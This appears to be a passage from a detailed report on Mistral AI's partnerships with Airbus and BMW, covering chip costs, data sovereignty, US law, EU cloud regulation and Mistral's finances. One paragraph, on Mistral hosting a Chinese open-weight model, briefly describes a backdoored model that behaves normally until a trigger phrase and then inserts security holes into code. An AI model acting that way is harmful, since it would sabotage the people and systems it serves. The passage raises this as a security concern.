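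A company that designs its own chip also saves money by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, since Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make. But the company usually needs a partner to turn the design into something a factory can produce. For this work, OpenAI pays Broadcom, an American chip company whose margins are lower than Nvidia's but still high.

Suppose that €100 of inference consists of €60 for chips, €10 for electricity and €30 for buildings, networks and staff. If a custom chip does the same work for 40% less money, it saves €24, and a third off the electricity bill saves about €3 more. The total saving is 27%, even though the chips are 40% cheaper. (These figures are invented, apart from the saving in electricity.)

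### What Mistral would give up

A company has to settle a chip's design years before it knows which models the chip will run. Large 4 has about 150 times as many parameters as Mistral 7B, which came out three years earlier. A chip with just enough memory for Mistral 7B would have been a poor choice for Large 4.

OpenAI reduced this risk by making Jalapeño suitable for language models in general, including its competitors'. Shan and colleagues stress that the press was wrong to describe it as a chip for OpenAI's models alone. Jalapeño's efficiency comes largely from designing the chip and its software together, so Mistral would need strong teams for both.

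The software is a large job because each new family of models needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. Some of OpenAI's are about 3,000 lines long. AI has made this work much faster. Using its own coding models, OpenAI got three unfamiliar open-weight models running well within two months. Mistral could use AI in the same way, though Large 4 is worse at programming than the models OpenAI used.

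Even with its own inference chip, Mistral would need Nvidia's chips, or something similar, for training. It would probably need them for some of its rental business too, because companies that rent bare chips already have software written for Nvidia's. Its own chip could cut costs only for the models Mistral runs itself.

Mistral would also need years to produce its own chip in large numbers. OpenAI started assembling its chip team in mid-2024 and sent the finished design to the factory in November 2025. It plans to install the first chips by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output only towards the end of 2027. If Mistral started in January 2027 and worked equally fast, it would have large numbers of chips in mid-2030, and they would have to compete with whatever Nvidia was selling by then.

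### When a chip would pay for itself

Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars, or about €435 million. This pays for skilled engineers and for making sure that the manufacturing process produces no defects. A round €500 million leaves a little for software. If the chip saves 30% of inference spending and stays in use for three years, Mistral breaks even when:

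annual inference spending = cost of the programme ÷ (saving × years)

= €500 million ÷ (0.30 × 3) ≈ €556 million

Only the design cost has a source; the saving and the three years are assumptions. The answer changes a lot with the saving:

| Saving on inference | Annual spending needed, €500 million programme | Annual spending needed, €1 billion programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1,667 million | €3,333 million |
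| 20% | €833 million | €1,667 million |
| 30% | €556 million | €1,111 million |
| 50% | €333 million | €667 million |

The last column allows for a disappointing first chip followed by a second that works. Successful chip programmes also need later generations, and OpenAI is already well into designing its second.

Mistral has not published what it spends on inference. DigitalToday reported that the company was aiming for €1 billion of revenue in 2026, up from €200 million in 2025. Inference would have to cost €556 million, more than half of this year's target, before a chip made sense. Mensch told a French parliamentary committee that Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development this year, according to longform.social. A €500 million programme spread over two and a half years would take up a fifth of a budget that size each year.

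A $60,000 chip spread over five years costs $12,000 a year, so €556 million a year (about $640 million) pays for around 53,000 chips, ignoring electricity and rent. Mistral has announced 31,800 for Bruyères-le-Châtel, and it trains models on many of them. Its 2027 power target would be enough for roughly 63,000 to 100,000. So even if Mistral meets the target, between half and five-sixths of its chips would have to run models for its own customers. Chips it rents to Microsoft wouldn't count, nor would any in the data centres of customers such as Airbus.

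Mistral is therefore too small for its own chip in 2026, but that might change by 2030 if its inference business grows as fast as it hopes. Until then, it looks more sensible to buy from one of the chip designers it is testing. The designer can spread the €500 million over many customers, and Mistral can stop buying if Nvidia's next chip is better.

### Google, Amazon and OpenAI

The companies with successful chips are all much larger than Mistral. Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* noted that Google and Amazon developed theirs over many years. Both had huge cloud businesses in which to use them.

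Google's eighth generation of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) has separate chips for training and inference. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reported that Google began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026 but expects most of the revenue in 2027. Selling chips to others spreads the cost of designing them. Mistral could try selling chips to manufacturers that run its models on-premises, but it would have to support hardware in dozens of factories and offices.

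Amazon's chip, Trainium, handles most of the inference on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon rents out AI models. Amazon expects Trainium to save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once it is used at full scale. This forecast comes from the chip's seller, but outside demand supports it. Amazon reported that its chip business had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue by the second quarter of 2026, more than twenty times Mistral's revenue target. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had made multi-year commitments to use Trainium.

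OpenAI is the closest precedent for Mistral because it had never made a chip before. It designed the architecture itself (OpenAI, 2026). Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, and the electronics company Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks. This let OpenAI move quickly without building a full chip company. But OpenAI plans to install gigawatts of these chips, which is more capacity than Mistral hopes to have in total by 2030. OpenAI will also keep buying widely from Nvidia, for inference as well as training.

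Anthropic, which uses Google's and Amazon's chips, waited longer. In April it had not decided whether to design its own, although its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, about 26 times Mistral's target for 2026. In August it confirmed that it would develop a chip alongside its future models.

A company's size does not guarantee that its chip programme will succeed. Meta and Microsoft, two of the world's richest companies, have worked on their own chips for years. Shan and colleagues wrote in August that both programmes had yet to succeed, although they began before OpenAI's. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* is more favourable, and reports that Meta planned to put a chip into production in September and to deploy its most advanced one widely in late 2027.

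### Foreign factories

A chip designed in Paris would still depend on factories in Asia, as Jotunn8, an inference chip from the French company VSORA, does. VSORA announced the start of production in October 2025, according to Design & Reuse's *VSORA Launches Europe’s Most Powerful AI Inference Chip* (2025). DataCentreNews UK reported that the design uses a manufacturing process and a packaging method from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Jalapeño. The packaging joins the processor to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a very fast type that comes largely from South Korea.

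Europe has one essential supplier in ASML, whose lithography machines TSMC and Samsung use. But Mistral would still need a factory equipped with those machines to make its chips. Mensch told CNBC that this dependence would not change soon and was "not that much of a problem", because Europe, Asia and the United States all need one another to make chips. He hopes that building data centres in Europe will eventually create enough demand to persuade TSMC, Samsung or the Korean memory maker SK Hynix to open a factory there.

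His argument is stronger for Europe than for Mistral. Taiwan has good reason to keep trading with the continent that supplies its lithography machines, but TSMC has little reason to favour a small French customer when capacity is short. Mensch said there were not enough chips or memory to meet demand. If Mistral designed its own chip, it would compete for the same factories and memory as Nvidia, which orders vastly more of both.

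Samsung could help, since it makes memory and manufactures chips for other companies. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* (2026) reported that Mensch met the head of Samsung's chip division in South Korea in April to discuss chip supply. Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September, and Samsung (2026) announced a partnership to use Mistral's models in its chip business, for example to detect defects and adjust equipment. Han, a reporter for the Korean news site Edaily, wrote that the two companies would develop AI specifically for semiconductors.

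Samsung did not mention a Mistral chip or promise Mistral any memory in its announcement. By early December, Mistral had not announced its own chip programme.

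## What digital sovereignty means in these deals

Airbus used the word "sovereign" in the title of its announcement and again to describe the military tools it wants to run on its own premises. BMW did not use the word. Its chief information officer, Franz Decker, called industrial data "a key factor in translating artificial intelligence into value creation" in a release.

The press gave both deals the same political explanation. Euronews' *Airbus and BMW strike deals with France’s Mistral to bring AI* (2026) added that open-weight models and data sovereignty would probably be major factors in defence and aerospace purchases. That is plausible for Airbus, which builds military aircraft, but it doesn't explain why BMW would choose Mistral to study crash tests.

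People also mean different things by "sovereignty". The European Commission's research centre defines digital sovereignty as the EU's "capacity to exercise strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open to the world, according to the European Parliament research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Mistral used a narrower, customer-level meaning in September, when it called its products "genuinely sovereign" because customers can have the model weights and run the models on their own machines, under European law. This definition leaves out chips and shareholders, on which Mistral would do less well.

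### Six tests

A buyer can check sovereignty more easily by splitting it into smaller questions.

| Question | Airbus | BMW |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the supplier? | A French company's shareholders, some of them American, Dutch and South Korean | The same |
| Which law reaches the data? | Mainly European law on its own computers; American law too if it uses an American cloud | Unknown |
| Who holds the model weights? | Airbus can hold copies; its rights after the contract are unknown | Unknown |
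| Where does the model run? | On-premises for the military tools; Airbus chooses for the rest | Unknown |
| Who can cut off service? | Nobody from outside, if the system is isolated; the host, if it is in a cloud | Unknown |
| Who makes the chips? | Nvidia in Mistral's data centres; unknown in Airbus's own | Nvidia if Mistral hosts the model; otherwise unknown |

BMW may well have good answers. In the announcement that mentions its work with BMW in Munich, Mistral wrote that its models run on the customer's infrastructure with "no data leaving the organization". But that was a general description of Mistral's products, and BMW has not confirmed that it applies to the crash archive. The size of the archive doesn't settle the question either. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, BMW could send a petabyte to a data centre near Paris in about nine days:

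8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800,000 seconds

The biggest unknown for Airbus is whether it can keep using Mistral's commercially licensed models after the five-year contract ends, including any that Mistral adapted with Airbus's own data. It can keep using any model that Mistral released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Airliners often fly for 25 years or more, so a model on board would have to stay in use for several times the length of the contract.

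### How American law reaches data in Europe

The usual legal worry is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which the US Congress passed in March 2018. It grew out of a drug investigation in which a New York judge issued a warrant in 2013 for a suspect's emails. Microsoft refused to hand over those stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016, but Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

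Under the Act, a communications or cloud provider within US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Suppose Airbus stored a draft manual with an American cloud company in Frankfurt. To get the contents, a US prosecutor would normally need a warrant, and would have to show a judge good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The prosecutor would serve the warrant on the company in America, and its staff would copy the file from Frankfurt. Airbus might not find out until later. The Act doesn't allow American officials to browse a competitor's designs, although US intelligence agencies have separate powers under surveillance law.

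The provider can ask the judge to cancel the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. EU data protection law does not accept a foreign court order as sufficient reason to transfer personal data, so a provider can break one law by obeying another. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

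Customers often protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys, which leaves the provider with nothing readable to hand over. This helps less with AI because a language model needs a document's unencrypted text to answer questions about it. Some newer processors can keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, but then the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

If Airbus runs Mistral's model on-premises, meaning on its own computers, Mistral holds no copy of the documents, so a warrant served on Mistral would not produce them. Airbus would also know about any demand for its files, because the authorities would have to come to Airbus.

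American courts can still make demands of Airbus and BMW directly, because Airbus has an assembly line in Mobile, Alabama, and BMW has a large factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The US Department of Justice was one of the parties to Airbus's €3.6 billion bribery settlement in 2020. US arms export rules also apply to American technical data on any computer. If a military drawing contains details of an American radar, Airbus must obey those rules even if it processes the drawing with a French model on a computer in Toulouse.

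Mistral may also be subject to the CLOUD Act. The Act can apply to a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States, and Mistral has an office in California. Since August, it has also let customers choose whether their requests run in Europe or the US. A prosecutor could therefore argue that Mistral must produce data it holds in France. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, and France would probably resist. Mistral's hosted service is thus only somewhat safer from American law than an American company's, while its on-premises software is much safer than either.

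### When suppliers have cut customers off

A foreign government can also make a supplier stop serving a customer. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but even on its account, one official lost his email because of the US sanctions.

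European sanctions can have the same effect. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it. India had not imposed sanctions on Nayara, and the company had paid for its licences. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Two other cases are closer to Airbus's business. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been sharing through a system run by the American company Maxar. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its AI models to companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operated. Anthropic made this decision under its own policy, citing national security, so a customer can lose access to a model without a government order.

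None of these cases involved a big European manufacturer. A US government that wanted to hurt Airbus would also have far more powerful options than cutting off a language model. Every A320neo has engines made wholly or partly by American companies. In May 2025 the US suspended exports of engine technology to COMAC, Airbus's Chinese rival, and lifted the restriction in July. If the US did the same to Airbus, production would stop no matter how sovereign the company's software was.

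This is a good reason to doubt that Mistral could make Airbus independent of the United States, but the on-premises licence still has some use. Sanctions against one air force, or a change in an American developer's policy on military use, are much more likely than an embargo on Airbus. Airbus could keep its coding assistant running in either case, because the weights would be on its own computers.

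### Foreign chips, money and models at Mistral

Mistral's reliance on Nvidia is the most obvious weakness in its claim to sovereignty. The US government showed how it could use this kind of dependence in January 2025 by publishing a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. France and Germany were exempt, but Poland and Austria were not, so the rule would have split the EU's single market. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

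Still, a chip embargo would take effect slowly. Nvidia has said its processors contain no kill switch, and chips already installed in France would keep running. If Mistral normally replaced a fifth of its chips each year, it might lose about 20% of its capacity after one year of an embargo. A cloud provider that locks a customer's account cuts off the whole service at once. Airbus could also buy spare processors before an embargo, but it could not stockpile a service that runs only on another company's machines.

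Foreign shareholders matter less than chips for the legal question. The CLOUD Act depends on who controls the data and where that company does business, so a small stake held by an American fund doesn't bring Mistral's data under American law. The risk is that foreign shareholders gain control of Mistral or that an American company buys it. France's SecNumCloud standard for secure cloud services offers a benchmark for the first risk, limiting any one non-EU shareholder to 24% of a provider and all non-EU shareholders together to 39%. Mistral has not published a full breakdown of its ownership since Samsung led its September funding round, so outsiders can't tell whether it would meet those limits. The French government can block a takeover by a non-EU company because AI is on its list of sensitive technologies. Neither Airbus nor BMW has said whether its contract would allow it to leave if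 Mistral were taken over.

The data centre at Les Ulis involves another American company, the landlord Digital Realty, which has its headquarters in Texas. A landlord that supplies power and cooling doesn't normally have access to what is on its tenants' computers, but it can affect whether those computers run.

Mistral says it processes requests to its hosted service in the region the customer has chosen, except for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to sub-processors elsewhere. These are other companies that handle some of the data for Mistral, for example to provide technical support. A safeguard written into a contract doesn't override a court order, so a customer with secret drawings would want a list of these companies and the data each one gets. The exception doesn't apply to a model running on Airbus's own isolated computers.

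In August Mistral announced that it would also host GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. This seems inconsistent with Pierre Stock's warning that altered Chinese models could leak secrets. Mistral says GLM runs on the same infrastructure and under the same regional controls as its own models. That addresses the simplest concern, that the model would send data to Beijing, because the weights cannot transmit anything by themselves. But a developer could train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, then insert a security hole into the code it writes. The risk is greatest when the model works as an agent with access to the internet or to a company's programs. Neither Airbus nor BMW has said that it uses GLM.

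The Chinese model also shows a problem with Mistral's definition of sovereignty. If a customer becomes sovereign by holding the weights and running them on its own premises, then a customer running GLM or an American open-weight model on a server in Toulouse is as sovereign as one running Large 4. Mistral can add a European team that adapts the model, repairs it and produces the next version, under contracts that European courts can enforce. This could be worth a lot to Airbus, but it depends on Mistral surviving and keeping up with its competitors, which holding a copy of today's weights does not guarantee.

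### The American suppliers Airbus and BMW still use

Airbus decided in 2018 to move about 130,000 employees from Microsoft's office software to Google's. It built Skywise, the platform on which airlines share maintenance data, with the American company Palantir. An engineer could draft a document with a Mistral model on Airbus's own computers and then share it through Google's software, which would put a copy within reach of a CLOUD Act warrant. So Airbus gets the full benefit of running the model on-premises only if it also controls where the results go. This is fairly easy for classified military work, which Airbus already has to keep separate, but harder for a maintenance manual that passes through many departments.

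The move to Scaleway will help, though perhaps less than the number of applications suggests. In December 2025, the technology news site The Register described a plan to move programs for production, finance and aircraft design out of Airbus's own data centres. The move may therefore do more to prevent future dependence on American clouds than to reduce existing dependence.

BMW has even closer ties to American suppliers. In 2022 it chose Amazon's cloud for the data from its next generation of cars. At the CES technology fair in January 2026, it presented the iX3 with a voice assistant built on Amazon's Alexa+. Mistral works with Amazon on Alexa+, so some of Mistral's work may reach BMW's drivers through an American company.

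Another BMW project resembles the crash work more closely. By 2024 BMW had used Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models to build an assistant that lets engineers ask questions in ordinary language about data from test cars. BMW already had an American supplier for much the same tool when it signed with Mistral. It could have added Mistral for several reasons, such as the chance to train a model on its own archive, a lower price, or less dependence on Microsoft, but it has publicly given only the first.

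BMW announced in 2025 that it would use models from Alibaba and DeepSeek in its cars in China. Together, these choices look like a policy of using different suppliers for different markets and jobs. This gives BMW some protection, because no single government or company could shut down all of its AI. But it isn't a turn away from the United States, and press coverage that presented it as one went further than BMW did.

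### EU rules for public buyers

No EU law requires Airbus or BMW to buy European AI. The rules the EU was discussing in late 2026 mostly cover cloud services for public authorities. The Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June, six days after Mistral's summit. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justifies the act on the grounds that three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. It also mentions both risks described above, foreign laws that require data to be handed over and foreign decisions that interrupt a service.

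The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would sort cloud services into four levels. The table draws on two law-firm summaries, WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026) and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
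| 1 | The provider checks where customer data are and how it oversees subcontractors, then publishes a statement of conformity |
| 2 | An independent auditor also examines where staff are, how the provider may use data to train AI, and its software security |
| 3 | Staff are generally EU citizens, and no foreign country or company controls the provider or its relevant subcontractors, with some exceptions |
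| 4 | Sensitive data stay in the EU, foreign control is ruled out, and the provider has effective control over critical software |

Each member state would decide which level each of its public services needs. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reported that the Commission would provide guidance and keep a central register of approved services. The Commission could also recognise certain foreign countries, whose companies could then qualify for level 3.

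The US CLOUD Act may prevent American providers from legally meeting level 4, and level 3 unless the Commission recognises the United States. But Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, found that even level 2 would leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the big American companies. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud in Sensitive Government* (2026) therefore went too far in claiming that no American provider could legally meet these standards. Warso and Irion estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1, and they think the proposed Act is more likely to preserve the present market than to change it.

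They also criticise the proposal for examining dependence on foreign software but not hardware. Mistral would benefit because its Nvidia chips would not count against it. Mistral could still have trouble meeting the upper levels. A reviewer would have to decide whether Digital Realty is a "relevant subcontractor" at Les Ulis, and a transfer of sensitive data to a sub-processor outside the EU would break the rule for level 4. Mistral would also have to staff the service mostly with EU citizens.

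The Act might affect Airbus and BMW indirectly. A ministry that needs level 3 for its own data might demand the same from a manufacturer that stores those data, and the manufacturer would then need a suitable cloud. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, lists the indirect effects on private companies among its main concerns about the proposal. The Act could also bring funding, since its research programme would support "frontier AI, physical AI and industrial AI", which closely matches Mistral's plans.

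Earlier in 2026, before the Commission proposed the Act, a large majority of members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens, called for an ambitious law, as heise online's *Digital liberation* reported. Weeks before the Commission published its proposal, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gave the Commission's supporting analysis a negative verdict when it was submitted a second time. The board, which is part of the Commission, judges the quality of the evidence rather than the policy itself, but its verdict gives opponents an argument. Many of these opponents are non-EU companies that consider the Act discriminatory.

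In November members of Parliament argued that the Act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Act was still a proposal on 18 November, when Parliament's researchers updated their briefing. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it before public buyers have to follow it.

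### The Paris agreement of December 2026

Mistral, Airbus and BMW all joined a new European agreement on 2 December. They and five other companies (ASML, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) pledged at a summit in Paris to work together on AI projects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists several:

| Companies | Project |
|---|---|
| Mistral and ASML | European computing capacity for advanced AI models |
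| Airbus, BMW, Siemens and ASML | Large centres for designing AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots |
| Airbus and Mistral | AI for the next generation of low-emission aircraft |
| BMW, Mistral and Siemens | AI models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulations |

The agreement followed months of political work. In September the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco Dutch tech dialogue Europe will bridge the tech gap* (2026) promised "bankable projects" and closer links between European buyers and suppliers, and named the companies' Tech Creators Coalition as a partner. Seven of the eight companies had already published a joint appeal, Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, which described Europe's loss of competitiveness as a crisis "largely of our own making". BMW joined the other seven in December, the clearest sign so far that it wants to take part in the political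 project as well as improve its crash analysis.

At the summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. The chip project comes closest to doing this because both of Mistral's deals are least sovereign in their chips, although the new chips would still be made in Asia.

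The two projects extend Mistral's existing work. For Airbus, low-emission aircraft are a much bigger task than the work on parts and documents it described in May. Siemens joins BMW's project. It acquired Radioss, a solver for crash simulations, when it bought the engineering software company Altair in 2025. Siemens's involvement could help Mistral connect its models to conventional software, although BMW has not said it will use Radioss.

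The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to European output by 2030 to 2035, nearly 1% of the EU's economy. Reports of the summit don't include the basis for this estimate, or any budgets or deadlines for the four projects. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion, or roughly €100 million each. The Commission is preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in such work.

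## Revenue, financing and competitors

Mistral can charge an industrial customer for licences, computing power, custom training and its engineers' time. Neither Airbus nor BMW has said how its payments are split among these. The split largely determines whether Mistral can grow like a software company or must keep adding staff to grow, as a consultancy does.

### What an industrial customer pays for

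Licences are Mistral's best business because it can sell the same model to a second aircraft maker at almost no extra cost, and a customer that installs the model on-premises also pays for the chips and electricity. Mistral says on its pricing page that commercial deployments need a licence from the company. That can't be true of every model, since Mistral 7B is released under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, and Airbus could run it without paying Mistral. Paying customers must want something more, such as models released on stricter terms, software for building agents, or technical support.

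Mistral can also sell computing power to any number of customers, but it has to buy the chips first. Suppose it rents out a $60,000 chip, roughly what it borrowed for each one at Bruyères-le-Châtel, for $3 an hour and keeps it busy 70% of the time. The chip brings in:

$3 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ $18,400 a year

At that rate, a chip takes more than three years to earn back its price, not counting electricity and rent. At $1.50 an hour it takes six and a half years, and by then much better chips will be on sale. Mistral earns no rental income from a manufacturer that runs everything on its own machines. Microsoft will use Mistral's chips for developing AI and for its cloud services, according to the companies' joint release, carried by the Australian news agency AAP. Microsoft's payments could raise Mistral's revenue considerably even if no manufacturer bought anything.

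Mistral can reuse Forge, its training software, for every customer, but custom training also takes labour to convert each customer's old files and decide which simulations are wrong. Mistral probably can't resell the finished model, because it promises customers on its services page that "You own the result," and BMW would be unlikely to let a competitor buy a model trained on its crash archive. Crashtral is easier to sell widely because its training data came from public vehicle models.

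The engineers' time that Mistral sells is a form of consulting. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Mistral lists a package in which it helps define the project, assigns a dedicated AI engineer to build it, connects it to the customer's systems, monitors it and teaches the customer's staff to take over. It prices each job separately. To double this revenue, Mistral needs about twice as many engineers or prices twice as high.

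This work can still lead to software sales. If an engineer spends six months writing a program that reads one solver's crash files, the next carmaker that uses the same solver can have it in a week. Mistral then earns more from each engineer, if its contract with the first carmaker allows reuse. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the general problem as making research, infrastructure and applications work together without taking on all the constraints of each.

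### Revenue and the September funding round

At Davos in January 2026, Mensch said that Mistral should exceed €1 billion in revenue that year, according to Telecomlive's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was about $200 million, according to daily.dev's *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire*, a summary of a Forbes profile.

In February he told the Financial Times that Mistral's annualised run rate was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, and the company wanted $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* reported. A run rate is the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, as PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains. Recurring revenue is similar but leaves out one-off fees. Both measure how fast money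 is coming in at one moment, so for a growing company they are much higher than the past year's revenue.

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $63 million a day. At that rate, it would take OpenAI 18 days to reach the full-year revenue target Mistral set in January.

In April, Mistral forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*. This makes it possible to estimate revenue for 2026 as a whole. Suppose Mistral earned $33.3 million in January ($400 million ÷ 12) and grew by the same percentage every month until it reached $80 million in December. The growth is about 8.3% a month, and the year's revenue is:

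$33.3 million × (1.083¹² − 1) ÷ 0.083 ≈ $640 million

That is about €550 million, little more than half of what Mensch expected in January. Even if monthly revenue had jumped to $80 million in February and stayed there, the year's total would have been only about $910 million, short of the January target of €1 billion (about $1.16 billion). Mistral would have to beat its April forecast by a wide margin to meet that target. Some coverage does not distinguish the forecast from the target. Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, wrote that Mistral was on track for more than $1 billion "in revenue by the end of the year", which could mean either.

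Mistral announced its Series D, its latest main funding round, on 8 September. Investors put in €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Investors therefore received about 14% of the company. Samsung led the round with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock also invested.

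Several of these investors are also customers. ASML works with Mistral on its machines, BNP Paribas was Mistral's first customer, and Luxembourg's armed forces have a contract with the company. Samsung plans to use Mistral's models in making chips. Mistral did not name Airbus or BMW as investors, so their deals, whatever their value, are better evidence of outside demand than its deals with investors.

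The newest revenue figure is a forecast from the same day. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that the company should reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by December, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Mensch told CNBC that he expected to beat that figure "if everything happens as they are trending", according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). The last run rate that Mistral reported having reached was from February.

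If Mistral's annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion, its valuation would be about 24 times that revenue. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is about 21 times its estimated run rate of $47 billion in August. Investors paid slightly more for each dollar of Mistral's expected revenue than for each dollar of Anthropic's existing revenue. They must expect very fast growth or put a high value on having a European supplier.

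Mistral almost certainly loses money. Mensch put this year's research and development spending at €1 billion, well above the €550 million of revenue estimated here, and Mistral also has to pay for sales staff and data centres. He told the Financial Times that the new funds would give Mistral about as much computing power as the Chinese laboratories. Bergqvist said a stock market listing was an option but that Mistral was not in discussions about one.

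### How many customers the size of Airbus?

Nobody outside the two companies knows what Airbus pays, so the following is an illustration. If each customer pays V euros over T years, the number of customers needed for a revenue target is:

number of customers = annual target ÷ (V ÷ T)

Two published figures give a rough idea of V. The shipping group CMA CGM (2025) announced a five-year partnership with Mistral "supported by a €100 million investment", which averages €20 million a year. It is unclear from the release whether Mistral gets the whole sum. Sifted reported that the deal also put a dedicated Mistral team in CMA CGM's Marseille headquarters.

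The other figure comes from a framework agreement for Caisse des Dépôts and related organisations such as La Poste, worth up to €140 million over four years, or €35 million a year. The agreement starts with 40,000 licences and could grow to 100,000 users. ActuIA called it the main Mistral contract in France with a public price. Sopra Steria and Computacenter, the IT companies that won the contract, keep part of the money.

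| Assumed annual payment per customer | Basis | Customers needed for €1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | Half of CMA CGM's figure | 100 |
| €20 million | CMA CGM's €100 million over five years | 50 |
| €35 million | Caisse des Dépôts ceiling over four years | 29 |
| €50 million | A much larger deal, invented | 20 |

Airbus's annual spending on Mistral can be estimated from the licences and experts it might use. At the Caisse des Dépôts ceiling, 100,000 users cost €350 each per year, so licences for 50,000 Airbus employees would cost €17.5 million. If Airbus also had ten of its nine-person teams at work, each with three Mistral experts at €300,000 a year per expert, it would pay another €9 million, for a total of €26.5 million a year. Mistral would need 38 such customers to reach €1 billion a year.

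They would also need 1,140 Mistral experts, but the whole company had 1,000 employees in May. Mistral can't reach its target by repeating the Airbus arrangement with every customer. Most customers would have to buy licences or computing power with far less help.

Mistral says it has more than 125 enterprise customers. If ten of them paid €26.5 million a year, the other 115 would have to average about €6.4 million to reach €1 billion. That is easier than finding 38 customers that pay as much as Airbus, but it is still a lot for a bank or retailer that mainly wants a chatbot. Microsoft's rent and individual subscriptions would lower the required average.

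### Will the projects outgrow the pilot stage?

Sceptics point out that Mistral announced its industrial partnerships without prices, volumes or timetables. The Next Web adds that Airbus, BMW and EDF have substantial AI programmes of their own, and that Mistral's products may replace parts of these or run alongside them as pilots.

A pilot can last a long time without becoming a real business. A few dozen engineers may like the assistant, and both companies may mention it at conferences. But if it doesn't cover every case, the department keeps its old software, and no manager wants to pay for both across the whole company. This could easily happen at BMW, which already had an assistant for test-car data built with OpenAI's models. A five-year agreement doesn't prevent this unless the customer has also promised to spend a minimum amount.

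Mistral's chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, told Nolan that most customers are already on "very large strategic" multi-year deals. She argued that these give Mistral healthier finances than labs that chase short pilots. Nolan compared the approach to that of Palantir, which also stations technical staff with its customers. About a third of Mistral's 168 open jobs involved selling to companies and working with them, according to the hiring tracker Zeki Data.

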